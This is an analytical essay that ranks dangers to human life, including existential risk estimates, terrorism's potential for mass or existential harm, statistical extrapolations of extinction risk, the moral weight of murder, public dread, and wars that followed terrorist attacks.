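If a supereruption happens every 17,000 years, members of the genus *Homo* have lived through more than a hundred. Most of them therefore can't have had a large chance of causing extinction.

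This reasoning concerns extinction, so it is little help in judging whether an eruption could permanently end civilisation, which hunter-gatherers didn't have. It also covers only risks that have stayed the same or fallen, which may not hold for disease, because aircraft can now spread one that would once have died out locally. Even so, anyone who puts the yearly chance of extinction from natural disease at one in 1,000 would have to believe that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times as dangerous, and perhaps 870 times.

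We can't draw similar reassurance about nuclear war from human history. President Kennedy put the chance of one during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that if just 0.1% of nuclear wars led to extinction, the risk in that year alone would have been more than four times their highest limit on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. The 0.1% is an assumption, but it shows that even a small risk from new weapons could exceed the risk from all natural causes.

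### Ord's estimates

Ord estimates the chance that each danger will cause an existential catastrophe within a century. His estimates are judgements rather than model outputs, and he intends them to show only roughly how large each risk is. The last column of the table multiplies each estimate by today's population of 8.2 billion and divides by 100 to give expected deaths per year. This calculation assumes that everyone would die, and it does not count future generations.

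| Danger | Ord's estimate for a century | Expected deaths a year among people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 2.7 million |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 82,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 8,200 |
| Supervolcanic eruptions | 1 in 10,000 | 8,200 |
| Asteroid and comet impacts | 1 in 1,000,000 | 82 |

Ord gives no separate estimates for terrorism and earthquakes. Earthquakes ranked third by recorded deaths, but they fall to the bottom here, below supervolcanoes, because no earthquake could end humanity. Pandemics stay at the top, but now because Ord considers engineered diseases more than 300 times as dangerous as natural ones, although they have killed hardly anyone so far. His figure for engineered diseases covers laboratory accidents and weapons made by governments as well as terrorists. His largest estimate, one in ten, is for artificial intelligence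 that doesn't share human goals.

If Ord is right about engineered pandemics, they deserve a very high priority even for someone who gives no weight to future generations. His estimate implies 2.7 million expected deaths a year, slightly more than the average for influenza and new coronaviruses in the simulation by Madhav and colleagues. The case for prioritizing supervolcanoes and asteroids depends mostly on counting future generations, because without them the expected deaths from extinction are modest.

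His estimate for supervolcanoes, one in 10,000 per century, may be too high. It equals one in a million per year. If all of that were the chance of extinction, the genus *Homo* would have had only about a 14% chance of surviving supervolcanoes for two million years. The estimate is more plausible if much of it is the chance that civilisation collapses and the survivors never rebuild it.

### Three ways terrorists could threaten survival

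Kallenborn and Ackerman, specialists in unconventional weapons, examine in *Existential Terrorism* (2023) whether terrorists could cause human extinction or a worldwide collapse of civilisation. They write that most terrorists want to change a government or its policies, and so have no reason to seek extinction. But a few have wanted to destroy humanity or most of it. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo underground, hoped to start an apocalyptic war. RISE, a group in Chicago in the 1970s, wanted to kill everyone else and repopulate the Earth with a small band of environmentally minded revolutionaries.

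Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of individuals would choose to end humanity. A group with that aim is harder to form, because all its members have to accept the same extreme beliefs. This offers some protection as long as an attack capable of ending humanity requires several people.

The most obvious way for terrorists to threaten human survival is a direct attack. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider engineered germs the only existing weapons capable of this that terrorists might plausibly make themselves, because contagious germs multiply as they spread. The disease would still have to spread widely, remain deadly and defeat quarantines and vaccines. Terrorists couldn't get enough nuclear weapons to threaten humanity, but they might trick governments into using theirs. For example, they could make an early-warning system show a false missile attack, or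 bomb a city and plant evidence against a rival state.

Terrorists could also sabotage humanity's defences against another threat. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat*, a shorter account by the same two researchers, describes a scenario in which a 20-kilometre asteroid is heading for Earth and a cult leader drives a truck bomb onto the launch pad where NASA is fuelling a rocket to deflect it. Repairs would take three weeks, too long to stop the asteroid. The attack would require only a truck and fertiliser, but the opportunity would almost certainly never arise, because kilometre-sized impacts happen only about once in 500,000 years. Peace talks between nuclear powers are a more ordinary target, though negotiators could usually meet again.

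The remaining route is systemic harm, which doesn't require anyone to want extinction. An attack with an engineered germ might kill a limited number of people but lead governments to ban research that scientists later need to stop a natural pandemic. A nuclear explosion in New York might take money and attention away from other dangers for decades. An attack could also give future dictators an excuse to seize power, as the Reichstag fire did for the Nazis in 1933. That could contribute to an existential catastrophe, if a permanent worldwide dictatorship counts as one.

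Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorism is extremely unlikely to cause existential harm, at least in the near to medium term. A direct attack would take extraordinary skill. Sabotage and systemic harm would take less skill but depend on rare coincidences. The assessment is preliminary and gives no probabilities, so it can't establish exactly how terrorism ranks against other threats. It does suggest that sabotage and systemic harm add little risk by themselves, because each would kill only in combination with another danger.

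Governments might also misuse the argument for putting human survival first. The United States justified torture and two invasions as ways of preventing another September 11. A government that believed the survival of humanity was at stake might try to excuse far worse, including genocide or nuclear war.

### Estimating extinction from past deaths

Vasco Grilo, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated these risks by extrapolating from past deaths. In *Can a terrorist attack cause human extinction?* (2023), he put the yearly chance of extinction by terrorism at about 4 in 10¹⁵. In *Can a war cause human extinction?*, he put the yearly chance of extinction by war at about 6 in 10¹⁴, or once in 16 trillion years, which is more than a thousand times the age of the universe.

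For war, Grilo used combatant deaths in each year from 1816 to 2014, as a share of world population. He fitted 111 types of curve to the worst tenth of those years. From each curve he calculated the chance that a single year of war would kill everyone, assuming that combatants are half of the dead. His preferred estimate is the median of the results from the 100 curves that fitted best.

Bear Braumoeller got a very different result in *Only the Dead* by fitting a power law to the death tolls of whole wars. By his estimate, any given war has a 1 in 200 chance of becoming at least twice as deadly as the Second World War, and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing at least eight billion people. The researcher Stephen Clare used these figures to estimate about a 1% chance that a war will cause extinction this century, or 0.0124% a year, which is about two billion times Grilo's estimate.

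The difference between counting by year and counting by war hardly matters. When Grilo fitted a power law to his yearly data, he got 0.0122%, almost the same as Clare's figure. The type of curve explains nearly all of the gap. Under Braumoeller's power law, a war that kills eight billion people is more than 200 times as deadly as one with twice the combatant deaths of the Second World War, but only about 17 times less likely. Grilo also fitted a more flexible curve, which makes extinction impossible because it bends downwards and stops before it reaches the whole population.

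Both curves match the recorded wars well. But even in the worst year of Grilo's data, only 0.15% of humanity died as combatants, or perhaps 0.3% with civilians included. Extinction would kill more than 300 times that share, and there are no data between those levels to show which curve is right.

The estimate also depends on the choice of the median. Among the 102 curves that fitted about equally well, the yearly chance of extinction ran from zero to 15.7%. The highest figures are absurd, because at those rates humanity would almost certainly not have survived the past two centuries. But the power law's 0.0122% is consistent with our survival. If it has a 1% chance of being right, and extinction is impossible under every other curve, the average risk is still about one in a million a year, or 19 million times Grilo's median.

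Grilo defends the median because one alarming curve can outweigh dozens of others in an average. He also argues that a power law must fail for large enough wars, since it assigns some probability to wars that kill more people than exist. That is a good reason to give the power law less weight, but using the median can mean giving it almost no weight. Deciding how much to spend on prevention requires an average that weights each curve fairly, and nobody has a reliable way to choose those weights.

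Aaron Clauset, whose studies of wars and terrorist attacks use similar methods, criticised Grilo's approach more broadly. The largest events are so few that they can, purely by chance, appear to become rarer faster than a power law predicts. A close fit of the kind Grilo measured is also a poor test for heavy-tailed data. In Clauset's words, "these calculations are fun, but they are not science." His own model of interstate wars gives a 50% chance of a war with a billion battle deaths within 1,339 years, but he has not used it to estimate the chance of extinction. Grilo accepts that his results could be wrong by many powers of ten.

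Grilo then used a longer record in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024), covering deaths in conflicts from 1400 to 2000, including civilian deaths. His estimate of the annual extinction risk again depended heavily on the curve he fitted, ranging from zero to about 5%. At 5%, humanity would have had about a 4 in 10¹⁴ chance of surviving those six centuries, so he gave more weight to power laws fitted only to the very worst years. Using the worst 32 years, he estimated an annual risk of about 9 in 10¹², which is 140 times his earlier estimate but still negligible.

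This doesn't settle the matter either. The records include few of the deaths from earlier years, so Grilo increased the older tolls using guesses by Peter Brecke, who compiled the data. Brecke called them "not much better than a wild-assed guess". The correction moved the worst years from the world wars to the Thirty Years' War of 1618–1648. Many of the 32 worst years may therefore come from that one war, which would make them much weaker evidence about extreme wars than 32 separate wars.

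### Whether new causes make the past irrelevant

A bigger objection is that past deaths can't be used to estimate a danger that didn't exist at the time. Clare accepts that his estimate was probably too high, but thinks an estimate of once in 16 trillion years is far too confident for a world with about 12,000 nuclear warheads. He argues that new weapons and fighting across several continents helped make the Second World War so deadly, and that the possible size of wars has probably grown again since.

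The method could badly underestimate the risk of extreme disasters, as it does for asteroids. A curve fitted to asteroid deaths over the past 200 years would give almost no chance of an impact that kills a billion people, although craters and orbits show that such impacts happen. Grilo replies that wars require much less extrapolation, because deaths in the worst recorded year of war would have to be at most a few hundred times higher to cause extinction, compared with at least ten million times higher for asteroids.

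Grilo also replies more directly that the share of humanity killed by conflict each year did not clearly rise between 1400 and 2000, even though weapons improved enormously. Better weapons often come with better defences, and may make governments more cautious. He therefore wants extraordinary evidence before accepting that new weapons have made extinction at all likely. His separate estimate of the chance of extinction from nuclear war, which doesn't rely on past death tolls, is about 6 in 10¹⁰ a year, roughly 9,000 times lower than the chance he attributes to Ord.

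The reply works well against the idea that every improvement in weapons brings extinction closer, but less well for weapons that differ in kind from earlier ones. Nuclear weapons existed for only the last 55 years of the six centuries, and only two have been exploded in war. No one in that period released an engineered disease capable of spreading around the world. A record without such events can't show how deadly they would be.

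Grilo (2024) concluded in *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?* that the record of past epidemics doesn't rule out extinction by pandemic. He estimated the yearly chance of extinction from data that Marani and colleagues had collected on epidemics since 1500. Most of his estimates were between about one in a million and one in 1,000. The chance was negligible only when he used the two worst years alone, and he considered two years too few to rely on.

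Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting engineered pandemics, pointed out that this record exaggerates the danger from natural pandemics. Its worst years come from the 1500s, when European diseases reached people in the Americas who had never been exposed to them, and no large population is that isolated today. Grilo agreed, and guesses that the yearly chance of extinction from a natural pandemic is below one in ten billion. Kaufman also noted that the record leaves out engineered pandemics, which he considers the greater worry. Grilo replied that the share of humanity killed by epidemics has fallen since 1500 even though technology became cheaper and more powerful. But much of that technology was medicine and sanitation, and nobody was designing diseases to defeat it.

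Forecasters disagree about engineered diseases almost as widely. In a tournament on existential risks, the median forecaster with a strong record on other questions put the chance of an engineered pathogen causing extinction by 2100 at 0.01%, and the median specialist put it at 1%. Ord's estimate for a full century is about 3%, but it includes catastrophes short of extinction. If future generations don't count, the lowest of these figures equals about 10,000 expected deaths a year, fewer than earthquakes cause. Ord's estimate would put engineered pandemics level with the deadliest dangers in recorded history.

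## The case for counting more than the deaths in the attack

In a ranking by deaths, a bombing that kills 50 people counts the same as a landslide that kills 50. Many people think this understates how bad terrorism is, for three reasons. First, the bombers committed a wrong, whereas nobody is to blame for the landslide. Second, a bombing frightens people who were nowhere near it. Third, governments sometimes respond to an attack by going to war. The first reason raises terrorism's rank only slightly, but the third could in principle raise it above earthquakes.

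### What terrorism adds to murder

In *What's Wrong With Terrorism?*, Goodin argues that terrorists commit a further wrong, beyond crimes such as murder and kidnapping, when they frighten people for political advantage. Frightened people reason less clearly, which makes them less able to govern themselves. In his view, politicians who deliberately frighten voters to win power commit the same kind of wrong, though he accepts that mass murderers also do far worse things. A reviewer of the book in The New Republic objects that terrorists can also attack a dictatorship, where the people don't govern themselves.

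Samuel Scheffler's account, which *Terrorism and Moral Distinctiveness* (2025) examines in detail, is that terrorists kill some people to frighten others, then use that fear to destabilise society. The dead are therefore "means to a means". An army that shells a town, by contrast, may not care whether the survivors are afraid. Scheffler claims that this makes terrorism a different kind of evil from other violence against civilians, but he doesn't claim that it is worse.

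*Terrorism and Moral Distinctiveness* tests Scheffler's account on a businessman who kidnaps a competitor's child and demands that she close her company. The businessman also uses one person to frighten another, so the account needs to add that terrorists have a political aim. In a second case, a group falsely claims to have murdered some missing citizens and threatens more killings unless the government changes a policy. The group uses the missing people just as Scheffler describes, but without violence. The paper suggests that using people this way may reveal something especially bad about terrorists without making their acts worse than similar killings.

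Jeremy Waldron points out in *Terrorism and the uses of terror* (2004) that some terrorists may want to punish a population, express anger or shake people out of their complacency, rather than force a concession. A government can't defeat such an attack by refusing to negotiate, because the attackers have already done what they set out to do.

According to *A Straightforward Analysis of Terrorism*, David Rodin doubts that terrorism is special, since he thinks conventional war can have every morally relevant feature that terrorism typically has. Even the philosophers who disagree with him offer little support for giving a terrorism death many times the weight of other deaths. Scheffler declines to rank terrorism against other evils, and Goodin thinks the worst thing about terrorists who commit mass murder is the murder. Any large extra weight would have to come from the wrongness of killing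 in general.

### One murder or ten drownings

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson wrote that it may matter a great deal whether someone dies of natural causes or at another person's hands. Her best-known examples concern what a person may do, such as whether poisoning someone is worse than withholding the antidote. A government choosing between safety programmes faces a different question, because none of its options involves killing anyone.

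Suppose a town can afford either a police patrol that would prevent one murder or a lifeguard who would prevent one drowning. The victims are equally young, the murderer would never kill again, and neither death would frighten anyone else. Many people would still choose the patrol, perhaps because they think the state has a special duty to protect its citizens' rights. A contributor to AskPhilosophers replies that an early death is the same loss to the victim and the family, whatever the cause, but adds that laws can deter murderers and can't deter accidents. Deterrence is a reason to have laws against murder, but it doesn't help the town choose, because the town already knows that each programme would save one life.

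Mogensen (2015), in *Should We Prevent Optimific Wrongs?*, considers wrong acts that would have good results, such as pushing a hiker in front of a runaway trolley to save other people. He argues that our only reasons to prevent a wrong act are our reasons to protect its victims. If he is right, the town has no reason to prefer the patrol. *Preventing optimific wrongings* (2016) replies that, in important cases, bystanders are not permitted to let someone commit such a wrong merely because the outcome would be better. But a town that hires the lifeguard isn't relying on the murder to achieve anything, and it would prevent both deaths if it could afford to.

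Strict rules against killing don't necessarily make murders more important to prevent, either. Kieran Setiya argues that if a person shouldn't kill one stranger to prevent five killings, nobody else should want that person to. Yet in *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017), the philosopher Richard Chappell reads Setiya as treating an ordinary killing as roughly as bad as an accidental death.

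If the lifeguard would prevent ten drownings instead of one, choosing the patrol would mean counting one murder as worse than ten drownings. A resident who didn't know how she might die would prefer the lifeguard, who would reduce her risk of an early death by ten times as much. Anderson once argued that accidents and terrorist attacks are too different in kind to compare, but he acknowledges that governments have to make such choices anyway.

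Someone who thinks the state exists only to protect people from violence might still choose the patrol, but they should then make ordinary murder a much higher priority than terrorism. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated 458,000 homicides worldwide in 2021, about 80 times the number of people killed by terrorists in 2025.

A murder could reasonably count for somewhat more than a drowning, and certainly enough to decide between two otherwise equal options. But in *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks*, Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues (2010) say the value of preventing a terrorism death might be doubled because of dread and lack of control, not because killing is wrong. In a national survey, Americans valued preventing a terrorism death almost twice as highly as preventing a death in a natural disaster, but about the same as preventing a death on the roads. If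 they had objected mainly to murder, they should have valued preventing a terrorism death much more highly than preventing a road death.

Each terrorism death in 2025 would have to count 5.6 times for terrorism to match the average annual death toll from earthquakes this century. Any extra weight given to deaths because they are killings would also apply to war, which would put war even further ahead of terrorism.

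### Why people dread some risks more than others

In the late 1970s the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked several groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth. Only the experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each activity caused in a year.

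Later studies asked people to rate each hazard on many qualities, and Slovic summarised the results in 1987. Two groups of qualities explained most of the differences in the ratings. He called the first "dread risk", which includes lack of control and the potential for catastrophe. The second, "unknown risk", covers dangers that are new, hard to observe or slow to take effect. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. He thought the public had legitimate concerns that experts left out, such as whether people had agreed to take the risk.

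The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more critical, arguing that people who feel strong emotions focus on the worst outcome and neglect its probability. In one of the experiments he cites, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a possible loss of $20 or a possible electric shock.

| Outcome | Typical payment to avoid a 1% chance | Typical payment to avoid a 99% chance |
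|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A painful but harmless shock | $7 | $10 |

People would pay 18 times as much to avoid a near-certain loss of money as to avoid an unlikely one. For an electric shock, they would pay less than one and a half times as much. Sunstein concludes that telling frightened people how unlikely another attack is will probably not calm them, and that changing the subject may work better.

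### How much harm fear does

Fear is unpleasant even when it is exaggerated. If fear after September 11 reduced the welfare of each of 285 million Americans by just 0.1% for a year, the equivalent of losing about nine hours each, the total loss would be 285,000 life-years. The deaths themselves took away roughly 120,000, assuming that each victim would have lived another 40 years. So the fear could easily have done more harm than the deaths, but this depends on how much it reduced welfare, which nobody has measured.

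There is good evidence of serious distress soon after attacks. Sandro Galea and colleagues found that 7.5% of adults in most of Manhattan had symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder related to September 11 about a month afterwards, but only 0.6% had them after six months. News coverage can spread the distress. Justin Fox's column for Bloomberg cites a study which found that, after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, people who followed the coverage for at least six hours a day reported more acute stress than people who had been at or near the bombing.

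Janan Ganesh, a columnist whom Anderson quotes, thinks terrorism also threatens the institutions that hold society together. He writes that a 50-fold increase in terrorism would endanger civil order, while the same increase in deaths in the bath would not. Mueller and Stewart reply that September 11 did little lasting damage of this kind in the United States. Before the attacks, 88% of Americans were satisfied with their safety from physical harm, and the share rose slightly afterwards. About a quarter have told pollsters that the attacks permanently changed how they live, yet cinema attendance and leisure travel both rose in 2001 and again in 2002.

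These figures are an answer to Ganesh's point for a rich country with few attacks, but they are less relevant to parts of the Sahel, where armed groups attack repeatedly and people may have to abandon their farms or keep their children out of school.

Mueller and Stewart also estimate the total cost of several attacks, valuing each life at about $7.5 million and adding property damage, lost business and other indirect losses. The last column shows each total divided by the number of deaths.

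| Event | Deaths | Total cost | Cost per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 11, 2001 | 2,975 | $250 billion | $84 million |
| London bombings, 2005 | 52 | $5 billion | $96 million |
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | 3 | $500 million | $167 million |
| Orlando nightclub shooting, 2016 | 49 | $425 million | $8.7 million |
| One drowning in a bath | 1 | $8.5 million | $8.5 million |

Mueller and Stewart deliberately chose high estimates of the indirect costs, and think many of them should be considerably lower. Even so, the table shows how much the public reaction can affect the cost. The shooting in Orlando killed 16 times as many people as the Boston bombing but cost less, because much of the cost in Boston came from policing and shutting down the city.

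If every terrorism death did ten times as much harm as a drowning, the 5,582 deaths in 2025 would equal about 56,000 drownings, more than the number of people earthquakes kill in an average year. But a fair comparison must include the indirect harm from the other dangers. Earthquakes also frighten survivors and close businesses, and most of the harm that Noy and Doan attributed to COVID-19 in its first year was economic.

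### Road deaths after September 11

Fear can also cause deaths by leading people to avoid a small risk and accept a larger one. After September 11, many Americans stopped flying and some drove instead, which is far more dangerous over long distances. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer tried to estimate how many extra people died on the roads as a result.

Gigerenzer compared the number of fatal road crashes in each month before and after the September 11 attacks with the average for the same month in the previous five years. The numbers were close to average in the first eight months of 2001 and above it in each of the next twelve, when traffic on interstate highways also increased. In 2004 he estimated that there were about 350 extra deaths in the last three months of 2001. In 2006 he raised the estimate to about 1,500 over a full year, roughly six times the number of passengers and crew who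 died on the four hijacked planes.

The estimate depends heavily on the forecast of normal road deaths, much as estimates of excess deaths in a pandemic depend on the forecast of normal deaths. About 42,000 Americans died on the roads each year at the time, so a 1% error in the forecast would change the estimate by about 420 deaths, more than a quarter of Gigerenzer's total. Garrick Blalock and colleagues used a statistical model that accounted for weather and the economy, and found that the attacks may have led to as many as 2,300 driving deaths. Mueller and Stewart write only that "hundreds" died this way.

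Other critics accept that road deaths rose but question the reason. Jenny Su and colleagues reported in 2009 that the increase was concentrated in the north-eastern states, where police also cited a larger share of drivers in fatal crashes for alcohol or drugs. They suggested that the cause was worse driving under stress rather than people driving instead of flying. In a 2012 reply, Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer compared states and found that driving had increased most in those close to New York and those with plenty of highways and cars. This suggests that both fear and the opportunity to drive mattered.

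Under either explanation, the attacks caused the extra deaths. Adding 1,500 deaths would raise the toll of September 11 by half, a substantial correction for one attack but far too small to change terrorism's place in the ranking. September 11 is also probably an extreme case, since few attacks have scared people across a whole continent away from a form of transport.

### Whether officials should act on exaggerated fear

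Some former American officials argue that voters demand protection from terrorism and that a democratic government has to provide it. Mueller and Stewart answer that the public demands action but rarely specifies what kind. Nobody voted to make airline passengers take off their shoes, for example, so officials could choose the measures that save the most lives for the money.

They also doubt that spending on security calms people. After more than $1 trillion of extra domestic spending, many Americans still told pollsters that they felt no safer from terrorism than before September 11. If the money doesn't reduce fear, fear isn't a good reason to spend it, however harmful the fear may be.

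Mueller and Stewart also don't accept that officials must exaggerate the threat to keep their jobs. In 2007 Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, compared the risk of dying from terrorism to the risk from lightning and told people to "get a life". He won re-election two years later. They argue that even if honesty were politically risky, officials should accept that risk, just as firefighters accept that they may have to enter a burning building.

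The New Republic's review of Mueller's book *Overblown* partly disagrees, arguing that an individual can be right not to worry about a danger that a government should still spend heavily to prevent. The reviewer imagines a one in 100,000 chance each year of a nuclear or biological attack on the United States. Over twenty years the chance is about one in 5,000, which gives any one person little reason to worry but could be a good reason for the government to guard dangerous materials. This argument rests on the size of a possible attack, however, and would justify the same precautions if nobody were afraid.

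Fischhoff warns that officials who dismiss people's fears lose credibility. He recommends explaining how a danger works as well as how large it is. A government can do this at very little cost and without exaggerating the danger.

### Attacks that led to wars

The largest harm from terrorism may come from what governments do afterwards. The table compares four attacks with the fighting that followed.

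| Attack | Deaths in the attack | Deaths in the fighting that followed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarajevo, 1914 | 2 | 15–22 million | over 7 million |
| September 11, 2001 | 2,997 | 905,000–940,000 direct; 4.5–4.7 million including indirect | about 300; about 1,500 |
| Hamas attack on Israel, 2023 | about 1,200 | more than 70,000 in Gaza | about 60 |
| Pahalgam, Kashmir, 2025 | 26 | about 75 | about 3 |

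The ratios don't show how many deaths each attack caused, because some of the fighting might have happened anyway. A fairer estimate is

deaths due to the attack = (chance of war with the attack − chance without it) × deaths in the war

Estimating the chance that a war would have happened without the attack always takes judgement. The four cases are also a biased sample, chosen because fighting followed. Almost none of the attacks in START's database led to a new war.

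### Sarajevo, 1914

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb student, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and his wife Sophie. Terrorism in that period usually meant killing royalty and senior officials, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It is less clear whether Princip's group was fully independent of a state, because it got its weapons through a secret society led by the head of Serbian military intelligence.

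The shooting didn't make a world war inevitable, because at each stage that followed a government could have chosen differently. Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary, which sent Serbia a harsh ultimatum almost four weeks after the shooting and then declared war. Russia mobilised, Germany declared war on Russia and France, and Britain joined after German troops entered Belgium. Assassins had killed a French president in 1894, an Austrian empress in 1898, an Italian king in 1900 and an American president in 1901, and none of those murders started a war.

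Historians disagree about whether a general war was likely without the assassination. Austria-Hungary's chief of staff had urged war with Serbia more than twenty times in 1913 alone, but earlier Balkan crises had passed without a general war. Franz Ferdinand had opposed attacking Serbia, so his death also removed an influential opponent of war.

If a similar war had a 95% chance of happening anyway, the assassination accounts for 5% of the deaths, or 750,000 to 1.1 million. That is still more than twice the number of terrorism deaths START recorded between 1970 and 2014. But nobody could have expected such a result from two murders, and the total for war already includes these deaths.

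### The wars after September 11

In 2023, Brown University's Costs of War project put direct deaths in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen at 905,000 to 940,000 and indirect deaths at 3.6 to 3.8 million. The direct figure is based on records of people who died in the violence. For the indirect figure, the project assumed four indirect deaths for each direct death, an average from earlier wars.

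That assumption makes the larger figure much less reliable. In Afghanistan, for instance, child mortality fell by about half in the two decades after the invasion. It might have fallen faster in peacetime, but the country had already been at war for more than twenty years in 2001, so peace isn't an obvious baseline.

September 11 also contributed much less to some of these wars than to others. The United States invaded Afghanistan because al-Qaeda's leaders were there, and an invasion in 2001 would have been very unlikely without the attacks. The civil wars in Syria and Yemen grew mainly out of domestic conflicts after the Arab uprisings of 2011, although Islamic State, which fought in Syria, came out of the insurgency in Iraq. Very roughly 450,000 to 490,000 of the direct deaths were in Afghanistan and Iraq.

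Mueller and Stewart argue that September 11 made the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq politically possible but didn't require either. In Afghanistan, they think, the United States could have combined international pressure on the Taliban with police work, limited bombing and commando raids. Public support for invading Iraq jumped after the attacks but returned to about its earlier level within months, and the government's later campaign for the war didn't raise it much. But about half of Americans believed that Saddam Hussein was personally involved in September 11, and President Bush would have found the war harder to justify without the attacks.

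American presidents had responded to earlier attacks with more restraint. After a suicide bomber killed 241 American servicemen in Lebanon in 1983, Ronald Reagan eventually withdrew the remaining troops, and he easily won re-election the next year. After the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland killed 187 Americans in 1988, the main response was a long police investigation. Both attacks were far smaller than September 11, so they don't prove that voters would have accepted the same restraint in 2001. They are better evidence that voters would have accepted restraint toward Iraq, which had not carried out the September 11 attack.

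### Gaza after October 7

Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023 and took about 250 hostages. By the end of November 2025, seven weeks into a ceasefire, Gaza's health ministry had recorded more than 70,000 deaths. Its count includes civilians and fighters but leaves out most indirect deaths and probably many direct ones. A household survey led by the economist Michael Spagat estimated about 75,000 violent deaths by early January 2025, when the ministry had recorded about 46,000. The survey also estimated about 8,500 additional deaths from other causes, such as disease and lack of medical care.

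The attack and the war are much more closely linked here than in Iraq. Israel declared war within a day, and almost any Israeli government would have launched a large military response to an attack of that size. But the scale was still a choice. After October 7, Israel's leaders decided how heavily to bomb, how much food to let in and when to resume fighting after a truce in early 2025. Hamas's leaders decided to keep the hostages and to fight from tunnels beneath a crowded city. The attack therefore explains why there was a war, but it doesn't by itself explain why the death toll was about thirty times that of Israel's 2014 war with Hamas, which killed about 2,200 Palestinians.

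### India and Pakistan, 2025

Gunmen killed 26 people, most of them Hindu tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April 2025. India accused Pakistan of supporting the attackers, which Pakistan denied. On 7 May India struck sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, and the two countries exchanged missiles, drones and artillery fire until a ceasefire on 10 May. Pakistan reported just over 50 deaths on its side, and India reported more than 20 on its own. India also claimed to have killed over 100 militants, a figure Pakistan rejected.

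The attack risked far more deaths than it caused, because both countries have nuclear weapons. If the clash that followed had a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a nuclear war that killed 50 million people, the expected death toll from nuclear war was 50,000, about 1,900 times the number who died at Pahalgam. The probability is invented, but any probability above about one in 1.9 million would make the expected deaths from such a war exceed the deaths in the attack.

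A larger attack doesn't always lead to a larger response. In 2008 gunmen from the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba killed 166 people in Mumbai, more than six times as many as died at Pahalgam. India's government considered military strikes but decided against them.

### Preventing attacks or limiting the response

If attacks can start wars, preventing them may do far more good than just avoiding the deaths in the attacks themselves. The New Republic's reviewer makes this argument, saying that even if Americans overreacted to September 11, another large attack would probably make them overreact again, so the government should try hard to prevent one.

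The same evidence supports restraint after an attack at least as strongly as it supports preventing one. Preventing September 11 would probably have saved the people who died in the invasion of Iraq, but so would deciding not to invade. These are the same lives, so they can't be counted twice. Officials could have avoided the war simply by not starting it, whereas preventing the attacks required them to discover a secret plot in time. Restraint also denies some terrorists the reaction they want. Osama bin Laden boasted in 2004 that al-Qaeda could easily provoke the United States into military action that harmed it.

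Restraint also has risks, because a group that suffers no consequences may attack again. Many Indian officials came to believe that their restraint after Mumbai had encouraged further attacks. But a government can pursue the people responsible without invading a country that wasn't involved, so the case for restraint is very strong for Iraq. Some military response in Gaza was nearly inevitable, and how many people died depended mostly on how Israel and Hamas fought.

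The case for more counterterrorism is strongest where one attack could set off a war between nuclear powers, as in Kashmir. India and Pakistan can reduce that danger by stopping armed groups before they attack, and by agreeing in advance how to investigate an attack and how to keep military commanders in contact during a crisis. Elsewhere, the risk of war is little reason to spend more on preventing ordinary attacks, because very few of them lead to war.

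## Whether nuclear or biological weapons could make terrorism a mass killer

One nuclear explosion in a large city could kill more people than terrorists have killed since 2007, and a contagious disease released on purpose could kill millions. Terrorists have never managed either. The most alarming nuclear forecasts have not come true, and the more moderate ones would not raise terrorism's average yearly death toll above that of earthquakes, which is about 31,000. It is much harder to put an upper limit on deaths from biological weapons, because a single release could in principle kill as many people as a natural pandemic.

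### Forecasts of a nuclear attack

In *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004), the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison judged that a nuclear terrorist attack on America within ten years was more likely than not if governments did not change course. Allison (2018) later described the forecast as covering an attack anywhere in the world, which is more likely than an attack on America. He bet sceptical colleagues $51 against $49 that an attack would happen by the end of 2014, and lost.

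The physicist Richard Garwin told Congress in 2007 that the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city was perhaps 20% a year, though he added that it could be 10%. Arms Control Wonk's *Dick & Matt on the P(Terror Farm)* (2007) reprints the exchange with a reply by Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in nuclear weapons. Lewis points out that 20% a year amounts to a nearly 90% chance of at least one explosion over ten years. He thought the true figure was about a tenth of Garwin's, because terrorists would have such difficulty getting the nuclear material.

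Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, broke the forecast into parts so that readers could argue about each one. His example runs as follows:

1. Two groups in the world want a nuclear weapon and have some chance of getting one. Each has a 30% chance of trying in a given year, which makes 0.6 attempts a year.
2. An attempt to steal, buy or be given a weapon or the material for one succeeds 20% of the time.
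3. A group that succeeds has a 40% chance of ending up with a weapon that works.
4. It then has a 70% chance of getting the weapon to its target and setting it off.

The chance that any one attempt ends in an explosion is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 5.6%. With 0.6 attempts a year,

yearly chance of an attack = 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 = 3.4%

which comes to 29% over ten years. By coincidence, this was also the average answer when Senator Richard Lugar polled security experts in 2005. Individual experts' estimates for a decade ran from 1% to 50%.

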